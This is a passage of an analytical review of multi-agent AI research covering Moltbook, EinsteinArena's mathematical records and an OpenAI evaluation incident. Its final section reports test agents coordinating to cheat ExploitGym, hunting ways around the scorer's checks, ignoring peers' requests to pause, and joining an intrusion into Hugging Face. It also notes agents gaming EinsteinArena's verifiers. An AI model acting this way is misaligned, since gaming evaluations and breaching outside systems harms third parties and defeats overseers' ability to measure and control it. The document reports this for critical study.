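They suggest that the similarities may be a sign of complex collective behaviour like that of human groups. A simpler explanation is the site's design. Moltbook copies Reddit, including its ranked feed, and a feed that favours new and popular posts could produce lopsided attention and rapid decay with almost any participants. The curves also contain no information about quality, since they would look the same whatever the comments said.

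Yee and Sharma (2026) studied attempted cooperation more directly in *Molt Dynamics*. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites their success rate for cooperative tasks as 6.7% and describes the coordination as statistically detectable but not robust. It proposes 25% as the level where cooperation could begin to support institutions such as reputation and governance. Neither percentage is evidence that groups can do what a single agent can't without a comparison to how often one agent succeeds at the same tasks alone.

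### Telling owners from agents by the clock

Owners can tell their agents what to post on Moltbook, and for a time people could post without going through an agent, but all of these studies treat the posts as the work of agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and traced 1.5 million claimed agents to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that the flaw let people post as any agent.

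Li tried to separate human-prompted agents from autonomous ones by their timing. In the site's early days, an agent left to itself visited Moltbook on a schedule, every four hours or more, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. An owner who prompts the agent by hand does so at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

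Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 10 and 8 hours have the same average but give a CoV above 1. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

The data cover 55,932 agents up to 10 February. Among the 9,838 with at least five posts, the method classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. Of all the agents, only 2.7% were demonstrably regular and 9.6% demonstrably irregular, and the method could not classify the other 88% either way.

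Even the classifications it produces are doubtful. Suppose an agent visits the site exactly every four hours but posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, although no human has intervened. It would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

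A larger problem is that the site went down for about 44 hours from 31 January. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the outage could have a record of ten ordinary gaps and one of 44 hours. Its CoV would be 1.5, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes filtering out gaps shorter than a second but no correction for the outage. The results over time are consistent with this error. In the window from 30 January to 2 February, which contains the outage, 9.2% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 47.9% and then 39.3% in the next two windows. Short windows also make agents look more regular, and the mix of agents changed, so these higher figures are not reliable estimates either. But they are a reason to doubt that only 15% of active agents ran on their own.

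Li relies on the same outage as the main check on the method. When the site came back, every agent needed new login credentials, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. There are several difficulties with this:

- Every owner had to log in again, so a quick return is a sign of an attentive owner, who may or may not have been writing the posts.
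- An agent that posted both before and after the outage has the long gap in its record, which makes it look irregular whoever controls it.
- The 36.9% matches the share in an earlier version of the paper. The later version's own figure is 54.8%, which makes the contrast smaller.
- Elsewhere the paper states the opposite, that agents on automatic schedules resumed before human operators did.

Even the timing of the restart is uncertain. Li dates it to 3 February, which would make the outage 68 hours long rather than 44. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, and the data Li and colleagues collected for their socialization study include almost 20,000 active agents that day. If the restart was on 2 February, Li's "first six hours" began a day late.

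Other evidence that supported the method has also weakened. In Ning Li's version of 7 February, agents with irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no Twitter followers and to post promotional material. Both relationships disappeared in the version dated five days later, which used more data and a stricter method. Between the two versions, the share of autonomous agents fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, and the finding that autonomous agents attract more comments reversed.

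Timing works better for detecting bulk automation. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of Li's initial dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was twelve seconds, which hardly looks like conversation. Li attributes the accounts to one operator but concedes that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against a single operator.

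### Religions and manifestos

Moltbook became famous for stories about agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and declared hostility to humanity. Li traced these themes and three others: cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages, and talk of "my human". For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

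The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the ambiguous range, with a CoV of 0.88, but such content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the restart. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, which probably explains the "my human" posts. The origin of the secret-language stories remained unclear. Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent and concludes that the famous themes were probably human performances.

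That conclusion may be true, but the timing evidence for it is weak. Li could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, the chance that four picked at random include no autonomous agents is 0.847⁴, or about half. The declines after the outage also don't reliably separate human-prompted themes from others. The "my human" theme, which Li does not attribute to human prompting, became 3.9 times rarer, a steeper fall than for Crustafarianism (2.9 times) or consciousness (2.5 times). A topic can also lose popularity within a week even if no human prompted it.

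Better evidence comes from tracing particular posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, who looked into several viral screenshots and found that they来 from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Because the database was open and owners could dictate posts, Crustafarianism can't be used as evidence of what agents come up with on their own, though none of this proves that a person invented it. Even if agents did invent it, that wouldn't show a group capability, since one language model can easily invent a religion about lobsters.

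People probably did not write most of the ordinary traffic. De Marzo and colleagues point out that there is far too much for owners to control each exchange. But an owner can still write a standing instruction to promote a product, and the agent will then carry it out on a regular schedule. Regular timing is therefore weak evidence that the content was the agent's own idea.

### Do hubs explain the failure?

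Lu and colleagues blame Moltbook's failure on how its agents are connected, a problem they call topological collapse. A few hubs dominate the threads, and the other agents respond to a hub without engaging with one another.

Their analysis treats a post's author and everyone who comments within the same one-hour window as a group. It scores each group by how equal its members are in the number of groups they belong to across the whole site. A group of three agents that each belong to ten groups would score 1, while a group of two newcomers in one group each and a third agent in a hundred would score about 0.03. Moltbook averages 0.413, compared with 0.691 for 403 people at a conference, where wearable sensors recorded face-to-face contacts.

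The score depends on how active the members are across the site, not on who does the talking in a thread, so the two newcomers and the hub could take equal turns and still score 0.03. Reddit is a closer comparison than the conference because it has the same design as Moltbook. Reddit scores 0.524 in the same study, so its gap with Moltbook is 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the conference.

Lu and colleagues also flag 66.1% of accounts as possible coordinated puppets because they triggered at least one of four detectors. 37.0% of accounts triggered two detectors, and only 32 accounts triggered three. Almost all the flags come from two detectors, one for posts less than a second apart and one for near-identical posts, and a single agent repeating itself could trigger both. The detector for groups of accounts posting to one thread within seconds of each other flagged 27 accounts. The researchers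 checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. Even so, the 66.1% mostly counts accounts that look automated or repetitive, and every account on the site is supposed to be automated.

The researchers link hubs to collective failure by multiplying four network measures, including the equality score, into a single number that is meant to govern how well a new behaviour can spread. Replacing Moltbook's equality score of 0.413 with the conference's 0.69 raises this number by 68%. The number is proportional to the score, so it would rise by that much whatever the agents are like, but the researchers present the increase as evidence that equality matters most.

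The simulations test a narrower claim. In 1,040 runs, a hundred simple agents that did not use a language model could adopt a norm from agents they met. In some runs, agents met in pairs, and an agent had a 5% chance of adopting the norm from a partner who followed it. In others, they met in groups of three or five, and an agent could adopt the norm only if most of the other members had already adopted it.

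When 5% of agents followed the norm at the start, it spread to about 91% of the population if agents interacted in pairs, but shrank to 1.6% in groups of three and 0.3% in groups of five. When 15% followed it at the start, it reached 97% in groups of three. Lu and colleagues emphasise this sudden jump, which does not occur in pairs. But a new practice on a real platform usually starts with very few agents, and in their simulation a norm with few initial followers spread much further through one-to-one contact. This result follows closely from the rules they chose, since a lone adopter in a group of three cannot persuade anyone.

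They then repeated the exercise with 22 language models, which discussed whether to state a confidence level and use numbered points in technical conversations. The researchers put the agents into pairs, groups of three, groups of five, or threads around a fixed hub. They report that the equality score was the same for every model, and regard this as central evidence that structure matters independently of ability. But the score could hardly have differed between models, because it depends only on who met whom, which the researchers decided. In pairs it was zero for all 22 models because the formula applies only to groups of three or more.

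The choice left to the models was whether to adopt the norm, and under identical conditions adoption ranged from almost no agents with GLM-5 to almost all agents with GPT-5.4. If anything, this counts against the claim that the connections between agents matter more than the agents themselves. The authors reply that structure determines which outcomes are possible and the model determines which of them occurs. A good test of that would be whether the same model consistently adopts the norm more in equal groups than around a hub. The test they describe as universal across models instead compares the equality scores of the two arrangements.

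The largest gap, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured the spread of a convention, not joint problem-solving. They describe the extension to collective intelligence as a prediction they did not test. They also say they cannot tell from Moltbook alone whether its hubs come from the agents or from its feed and notifications, and that separating the two would take a second agent platform that works differently.

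## EinsteinArena: new mathematical records from an open platform

In March 2026, researchers from Together AI and Stanford University opened EinsteinArena, a platform where agents work on unsolved mathematical problems and a program scores their answers. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), which announced the first results, presents the site as a way to study what had been glimpsed on Moltbook, but with agents that have a goal. Within weeks, the site had the best known solutions to eleven problems. The most famous concerns packing spheres in eleven dimensions, where the record rose from 593 spheres to 604. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had previously raised it by one.

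AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), a write-up of a talk by James Zou, one of the researchers, reports him as saying that no single agent or model could have solved this problem by itself. If he is right, EinsteinArena has a group-level capability in the full sense. The record is solid, but the evidence that agents had to interact to achieve it is much weaker.

### A leaderboard that agents can copy from

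An owner enrolls an agent by giving it the site's instruction file. The agent can then fetch the list of problems and each problem's exact statement, required format and verifier. Because the verifier is public, an agent can test thousands of candidates on its own machine before submitting one. The site runs the same verifier on every submission and puts the score on a public leaderboard, where other agents can download the solutions and start from them. Each problem also has a forum, where agents ask what others have tried and report what failed.

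To register, an agent has to solve a hash puzzle, which means trying inputs until a scrambling function returns an output of the required form. This takes computing time, which discourages anyone from flooding the site with accounts. The puzzle proves only that a computer did some work, and a person could solve it with a short script, although Zou describes it as proof that a participant is an AI agent. To take first place, a new solution must beat the leading score by a minimum margin. Without that rule, an agent could download the best solution, improve its last decimal place and claim the lead.

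This design gives agents the clear task and lasting record that Moltbook lacked. To take first place, an agent must also publish its solution, which its rivals need to overtake it, so even agents with no interest in helping each other share their work.

The platform still needs a good deal of human upkeep. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that agents optimised aggressively against the scoring programs, and that the team had to keep strengthening them to exclude invalid solutions and numerical errors.

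### From 593 spheres to 594

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the answer is twelve, though Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory disagreed in 1694 about whether a thirteenth would fit. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*). In eleven dimensions, they have proved that it is at most 868. Listing the centres of *N* spheres that fit proves that the number is at least *N*. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, had found an arrangement of 592 spheres in eleven dimensions before AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

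EinsteinArena asked for 594. An arrangement of spheres either fits or doesn't, and an agent can't learn much from being told that it doesn't. So the site used a softer score, which AlphaEvolve had also used. Give each sphere a radius of 1 and put its centre at distance 2 from the origin. Two spheres then overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, and the score adds up all the overlaps:

score = Σ max(0, 2 − distance between centres *i* and *j*)

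The sum runs over all 176,121 pairs of spheres, and an arrangement is valid only when the score is exactly zero.

Agents made slow progress at first and then got stuck. On 8 April an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with a score of 0.0119, which was still invalid but was a new kind of arrangement rather than an improved version of the old one. Starting from this arrangement, CHRONOS, KawaiiCorgi and alpha_omega_agents itself reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude, while the same 17,088 pairs of spheres stayed touching or almost touching.

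The platform's score is hard to minimise near zero. Each term has a sharp corner where two spheres just touch, so the slope doesn't flatten out as the overlap disappears, and a search that follows the slope tends to overshoot. The solution was to change the loss function, the quantity being minimised, to the sum of the squared overlaps. This smooths the corner and allows the problem to be approximated by a long list of linear equations. An algorithm called LSQR finds the values that come closest to satisfying those equations, as measured by least squares. Together AI credits it with reducing the total overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen digits, so the organisers had to rebuild the verifier overnight, and it eventually used eighty.

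Even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ meant that the spheres did not fit. But by then the coordinates, suitably scaled, were extremely close to whole numbers, such as 1.9999… where the exact value was 2. The last step was to round them to those whole numbers, which made it possible to check every pair of spheres exactly. KawaiiCorgi's final submission scored zero, meaning that all 594 spheres fit in eleven dimensions without overlapping.

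### From 594 to 604

The open competition ended at 594 spheres, one more than AlphaEvolve's record. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the construction to 604, so ten of the eleven added spheres came from work the researchers initiated themselves. Together AI's announcement doesn't mention the 594, and a reader could easily conclude that the open competition produced all eleven.

The later work did build on the earlier result. The constructions with 594 to 600 points, and the one with 604, all share a backbone of 496 points. Sixteen of these have a single non-zero coordinate, 2 or −2, in one of the first eight positions. The other 480 have four coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. The four positions come from a list of thirty sets, and each set allows 2⁴ = 16 choices of sign. Any two sets share at most two positions, so the inner product (the sum of the products of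 matching coordinates) of two points from different sets is at most 2. Two centres at distance 2 from the origin are at least 2 apart exactly when they meet this condition.

The whole-number pattern stopped at 600. To go further, the final construction adds 108 points that use tilted axes in the last three coordinates, such as the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Of these, 96 have two coordinates of 1 or −1 among the first eight and a length of √2 along a tilted axis. Without the tilt, some of them would have an inner product of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 with a backbone point, and the spheres would overlap. With the tilt, the largest such product is

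1 + √2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.94

which fits. The remaining twelve points lie entirely in the last three coordinates, and 496 + 96 + 12 = 604. A patient reader can check the whole arrangement by hand, so nobody has to trust the platform's software.

The record still appears to stand. Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, gave 604 as the latest figure in September. But the size of the jump may be partly due to a weak earlier bound. In *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, Ganzhinov called the bound in dimension 11 "quite weak" and expected it to go well beyond 600.

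### A flatter curve, and a human idea

The second autocorrelation inequality concerns how flat a certain kind of curve can be. Take a function *f* that is never negative, and combine it with itself to get its autoconvolution *f*⋆*f*. If *f* describes the probabilities of a random number, then *f*⋆*f* describes the sum of two independent draws. The agents try to maximise

‖*f*⋆*f*‖₂² ÷ (‖*f*⋆*f*‖₁ × ‖*f*⋆*f*‖∞)

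where the numerator is the area under the square of the curve, and the denominator is the area under the curve times its greatest height. A curve with a perfectly flat top and vertical sides would score 1, but no autoconvolution has that shape. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610, and agents on EinsteinArena reached 0.9626.

They submitted *f* as a list of step heights. The earlier records used 50,000 steps, and Together AI's agent began by doubling that to 100,000. Four other agents then refined the solution, with JSAgent reaching 0.962214, before ClaudeExplorer moved to 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643. Part of this progress came from computing power. Any function with 100,000 steps can also be written with 400,000, so the finer grid can't lower the best possible score, but it does make the search larger.

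Bianchi and colleagues write that the main technique, Dinkelbach's method, emerged as several agents reported good results with it. The method replaces a ratio *A*/*B* with a difference. If the best ratio so far is λ, an agent looks for a function that makes *A* − λ*B* positive, because its ratio must be above λ. The agent then raises λ and repeats the search.

Kang, the person behind ClaudeExplorer, gives a less collective account in *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*. Kang describes directing a team of AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, but says that the breakthrough, the repeated use of Dinkelbach's method, was a human idea. Together AI's announcement also says that a student worked with the Claude model on the new bound and gave it advice. The collective account and Kang's could both be partly true, since Kang's idea may have spread to other agents once it was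 public. In that case, the group's contribution was to spread and refine a human insight.

Kang also found that a fresh agent with a good handoff document did better than a long-running agent with everything still in its memory, because the fresh agent didn't return to dead ends. This supports keeping a shared record, but the record in this case was one person's GitHub repository.

### How many records there are

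One version of the paper reports eleven records and another reports twelve. Together AI also counted eleven in its April announcement, but its list differs from the paper's. For example, it includes packing hexagons inside a hexagon, which is not among the problems described in the paper's appendix. The list also leaves out the second autocorrelation inequality and the Erdős minimum overlap problem, although the announcement discusses both as new discoveries.

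The verifier also establishes some records more firmly than others. For the kissing number, it checks every pair of spheres. For a problem related to the prime number theorem, a condition has to hold everywhere, but the verifier tests it only at ten million randomly chosen points, so a high score is strong numerical evidence but not a proof.

Some of the platform's records have already been beaten. In the Erdős problem, the goal is to find a function between 0 and 1 that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement, so lower scores are better. The platform reached 0.380871, but Bianchi and colleagues note in a footnote that SimpleTES, a separate search system, reached 0.380868. Tiny differences like this one decide who holds the record on these problems. On the autocorrelation inequality, where higher scores are better, Kang reports 0.96272 with 1.6 million steps,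 which is above the best score in Bianchi and colleagues' paper.

### Copied, but was copying necessary?

There is good evidence that agents on EinsteinArena used one another's work. After several agents had been stuck on the kissing problem, one published a new arrangement, and within days others were submitting arrangements with the same 17,088 near-contacts. Separate searches are unlikely to have converged on that pattern just after it became public. Zou also gives the example of an agent that asked on the forum whether anyone had tried a certain family of methods and was told what others had found. Exchanges like that were rare on Moltbook.

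Bianchi and colleagues also draw family trees of the solutions, and these deserve less weight. They inferred who built on whom from how similar the solutions were, rather than from a log of downloads. For the kissing problem they described each submission with 140 numbers, measured the distances between submissions and computed

similarity = exp(−distance ÷ median distance)

A submission's parent is the most similar earlier submission, provided their similarity is at least 0.48 for different agents or 0.42 for the same agent. The researchers chose the 0.48 threshold by hand. It corresponds to a distance of 73% of the median, so a "parent" need only be somewhat closer than a typical pair. Two agents that both started from AlphaEvolve's published solution could easily appear as parent and child. Some of the 140 numbers depend on the order in which a submission lists its spheres. A matching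 order would be much better evidence of copying, because an independent solver has no reason to use the same order, but the method combines these numbers with all the others.

Even proof of copying wouldn't show whether any agent needed to copy. The new arrangement of 8 April came from one agent. What followed was mostly numerical polishing with standard methods, and alpha_omega_agents did some of that itself. It might have reached zero alone a week later, in which case the other agents saved time but added no ability. Or it might never have thought of the least-squares step. An isolation control could settle this by giving the arrangement that scored 0.0119 to several agents working in private and counting how many reached zero. Nobody has published such a test, and Zou says that GPT-5.5 or a Claude model can't solve the problem alone but gives no comparison at equal computing effort.

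It is also unclear what counts as a single agent on the platform, which doesn't require people to disclose who operates an account or how much they help. ClaudeExplorer was a person with a team of agents, and the name alpha_omega_agents suggests that this account was a team too. If so, the "best member" of the population was already a group, which may have included a human expert. So the records might owe less to interaction among many agents than to a few well-run teams competing on a public leaderboard.

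Sharing did not help on the Erdős problem, at least early on. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads, but none had beaten the solution that the organisers' internal agents had already posted. The agents had everything that was available for the kissing result, including a verifier, a strong public solution to copy and a busy forum. This one failure doesn't show that interaction is useless, since the first solution may have been close to the best possible. But a count of records leaves out problems that a population discussed at length without making progress.

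### AlphaEvolve and the Station

Other systems have worked on many of the same problems, and the obvious comparison is AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve uses a kind of artificial evolution in which a language model writes programs that produce candidate solutions, an evaluator scores them, and the system refines the more promising ones in the next round. A single operator runs the whole process in private.

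The improvement from AlphaEvolve's 593 to EinsteinArena's 604 does not by itself show that interacting agents do better than isolated ones. AlphaEvolve also has a shared record, in the sense that its later attempts build on its earlier ones, though it lacks a forum and a variety of outside participants. Agents on EinsteinArena could also start from AlphaEvolve's published solutions, and they benefited from most of a year's progress in language models. With those advantages, a single well-funded search might also have passed 593.

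DualverseAI's Station is closer to a controlled version of EinsteinArena. It is a simulated research community in which a handful of agents, typically six, choose their own directions, run experiments, and publish papers that the others can read and build on. The agents come from several model families and have no central coordinator. The first paper, *The Station* (2025), reports a packing of 32 circles that scores 2.93957, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. In August 2026, Chung, Du and Wesley followed it with *Autonomous mathematical discovery in an open-world multi-agent environment*, which covers twelve construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. The Station's agents got new results on five problems. These included exact 604-point kissing configurations in dimension 11, which match EinsteinArena's number, and theorems about their structure.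 The agents also improved the lower bound in the Erdős overlap problem, which complements EinsteinArena's upper bound. Proving a lower bound requires an argument that covers every possible function, whereas one good example is enough for an upper bound.

A later study, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), compares the Station with other systems given equal experiment time. The agents received the research question from each of three recent machine-learning papers, but not the findings, and had no internet access. Du and Chung had split each paper's findings into ten to twelve items beforehand, and counted how many the agents rediscovered in their final report. The Station's six agents found 62.7% on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a root agent delegates work to others, found 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2, which has a central controller,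 found between 14.4% and 20.6% depending on the model.

This is better evidence than anything from EinsteinArena, because no human intervened during the runs and all the systems had the same experiment time. The gap is also large. On one task, the Station scored 75.8%, while the best rival system scored 19.2%. The Station still scored 57.9% without two features Du and Chung had added, a supervisor agent that holds the others to their research plans and a periodic prompt to reassess those plans.

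Still, the comparison is between two ways of organising work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of interaction between agents. The Station also combined three model families, while each rival run used one, and mixing models may have its own effects. The comparison lacks a baseline of six Station agents that never read each other's papers. They might do quite well, because the score rewards coverage, and six agents pursuing separate questions will cover more ground than one even without communicating.

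### What one model can do now

The single agent that a group has to beat is much stronger now than in April 2026, whatever the agents gained from one another then. In September, Yang and colleagues used Qiushi Engine, a private system of many agents, to set kissing-number records in nineteen dimensions between 25 and 55. In November, two papers reported new records that cover fourteen of those nineteen. For *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026), one person chose the problems and directed the work, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the searches, proved one of the lemmas and drafted the paper. At times several copies of the model ran in parallel. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) likewise had one author, who proposed the approach and the experiments, and one AI agent, which wrote and ran the code.

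These researchers worked without a platform, but some of them built on configurations that others had published. In dimension 25, Takhanov and Yun reached 197,058 spheres, and a public GitHub repository held a configuration with 197,579. Qiushi Engine shifted one layer of that configuration and fitted in one more sphere. The paper on dimensions 32 to 39 acknowledges other researchers for publishing the configurations behind two of the new results. Public files were enough for one team to continue where another had stopped, much as the leaderboard was on EinsteinArena. This suggests that the useful part of the platform may be the stored solutions rather than the conversation. Experiments can test this by removing the shared record.

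Single models have advanced even further on problems that require a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results by an internal model, including a formula for the largest possible volume in Ehrhart's conjecture, a question about convex shapes in any dimension. The programmer Simon Willison notes in an August 2026 blog post that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

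A partial answer came in October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems without a community to consult.

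These are different problems from EinsteinArena's, so they don't show that one model would have found the 604 spheres. But they do make Zou's claim harder to apply to current models, since it was about the models of early 2026. Giving the kissing problem to a newer model wouldn't settle the question, because the 604-point construction is now public and the model may have learned it in training. A fair test needs records that are still open. Half of the agents could work on a shared leaderboard and the other half alone, with the same verifiers, starting solutions and total budget.

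## The message board OpenAI's test agents made for themselves, July 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started sharing their work, and they soon had coordinators, job assignments and rules. Unlike the agents on EinsteinArena, they had not been invited to share. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Many of the agents tried to cheat on the test, which led to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

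*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the group worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had a copy of the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

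### From one request to 1,200 agents

The main board began late on the evening of 8 July, when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a short message asking for ideas in a shared internal service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were ones that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 such tasks among the 898 in the test, or 22%. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be beaten in the intended way.

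Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. After that, agents increasingly posted findings and ideas. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July as follows, not counting 5,161 files:

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
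| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The sorting rules, which AI agents helped to write, are based mostly on how a message begins, and they class greetings, thanks and acknowledgements as information. The first category, which makes up half of the traffic, therefore includes more than discoveries. Agents replied to one another in at least 24,778 messages, about 35% of the total. That count covers only replies that named a sender or a recipient, and the investigators think their rule missed many others. On Moltbook, by contrast, agents rarely replied to comments.

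The messages were terse, and an outsider would struggle to follow most of them. Agents often seemed to understand them immediately, even with very little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Copies of a model have little general knowledge to offer one another, as sceptics point out, but if this explanation is correct, they also need fewer words to share new findings.

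### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could continue the work. The new agent became the board's first major coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate rather than "own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of their assignments.

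Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July but fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. These figures are rough, because nine out of 30 is compatible with a true share from about 17% to 48%, and the 10% estimate depends on comparing counts from two different methods. Even so, they suggest that the agents divided the labour without a single commander, since other agents sent most of the assignments.

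The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file or a job, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a file a team needed disappeared from shared storage, and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate remembered that another agent had once waited a while before acting in an emergency. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed to hold off.

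These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about forty seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's automated jobs kept blocking a queue others needed and that the agent had ignored their requests to pause. The company concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

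New conventions could take hours to spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, created a mailbox because the main list had become too crowded. It then tried to reply to a colleague's mailbox that didn't exist yet. The colleague began using the system five hours later, and other agents then copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers check who wrote a message. Nineteen agents published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

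The group could change direction much faster than it adopted conventions. When one agent reported a breakthrough at Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90% joined the intrusion, though some only briefly. At its height, the intrusion took up about 60% of the board's traffic. Interest fell the next day, partly because the intrusion had produced little that helped the agents with their tests. The main reason was probably that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, possibly because something outside the group shut them down. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the intrusion were gone by then. Because so many ordinary members left with them, one can't tell how much the group depended on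 its coordinators.

### Pooled evidence and shared mistakes

One project shows both a benefit and a drawback of pooling information. The agents' computers sometimes restarted without warning, and many agents tried to find out why. A single agent would see few restarts, but the board could collect reports from hundreds. The first theory was that the computers were running out of memory. Agents then reported restarts with plenty of memory free, so the group could reject a wrong explanation that a single agent might have kept.

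The group was less good at finding the right explanation for the restarts. One agent predicted the next wave from very little evidence, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. The main coordinator then gave the problem to a new owner, who made little progress, and two large waves around midnight on 11 July surprised the group. Another agent then confidently forecast more restarts and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the restarts didn't come. Eventually an agent built a working automatic logging system, which seems to have revealed one fairly minor detail.

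The group's most wasteful mistake was about how the test was scored. Within hours of the board's creation, one agent had proposed a way to get the correct answers without solving the tasks, and another had confirmed that it worked. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached an answer. The founder passed this belief on to its successor in its notes, and hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version didn't include.

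OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". An agent that had found the shortcut would have passed by just submitting the answer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* oddly describes the collective as having "successfully completed its objectives", which can only refer to the intrusion. The agents were trying to pass the test, and there is no evidence that the board made them more likely to pass.

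### Experiments that cost an agent its own task

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless judge that the group reached several milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" probably could not have reached alone. These included getting partial information about how the scorer ran and building a set of shared tools and monitoring systems.

Their best argument concerns experiments in which an agent risked its own task. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn what happens next, but other agents on the board could if it arranged for them to receive the information. The same is true of an experiment that may crash the agent running it. In one early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might end its run, announced what it was about to do and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others had concluded that the damage was permanent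 and warned everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone would have made the same discovery only by ending its own run, and no one could have used the result.

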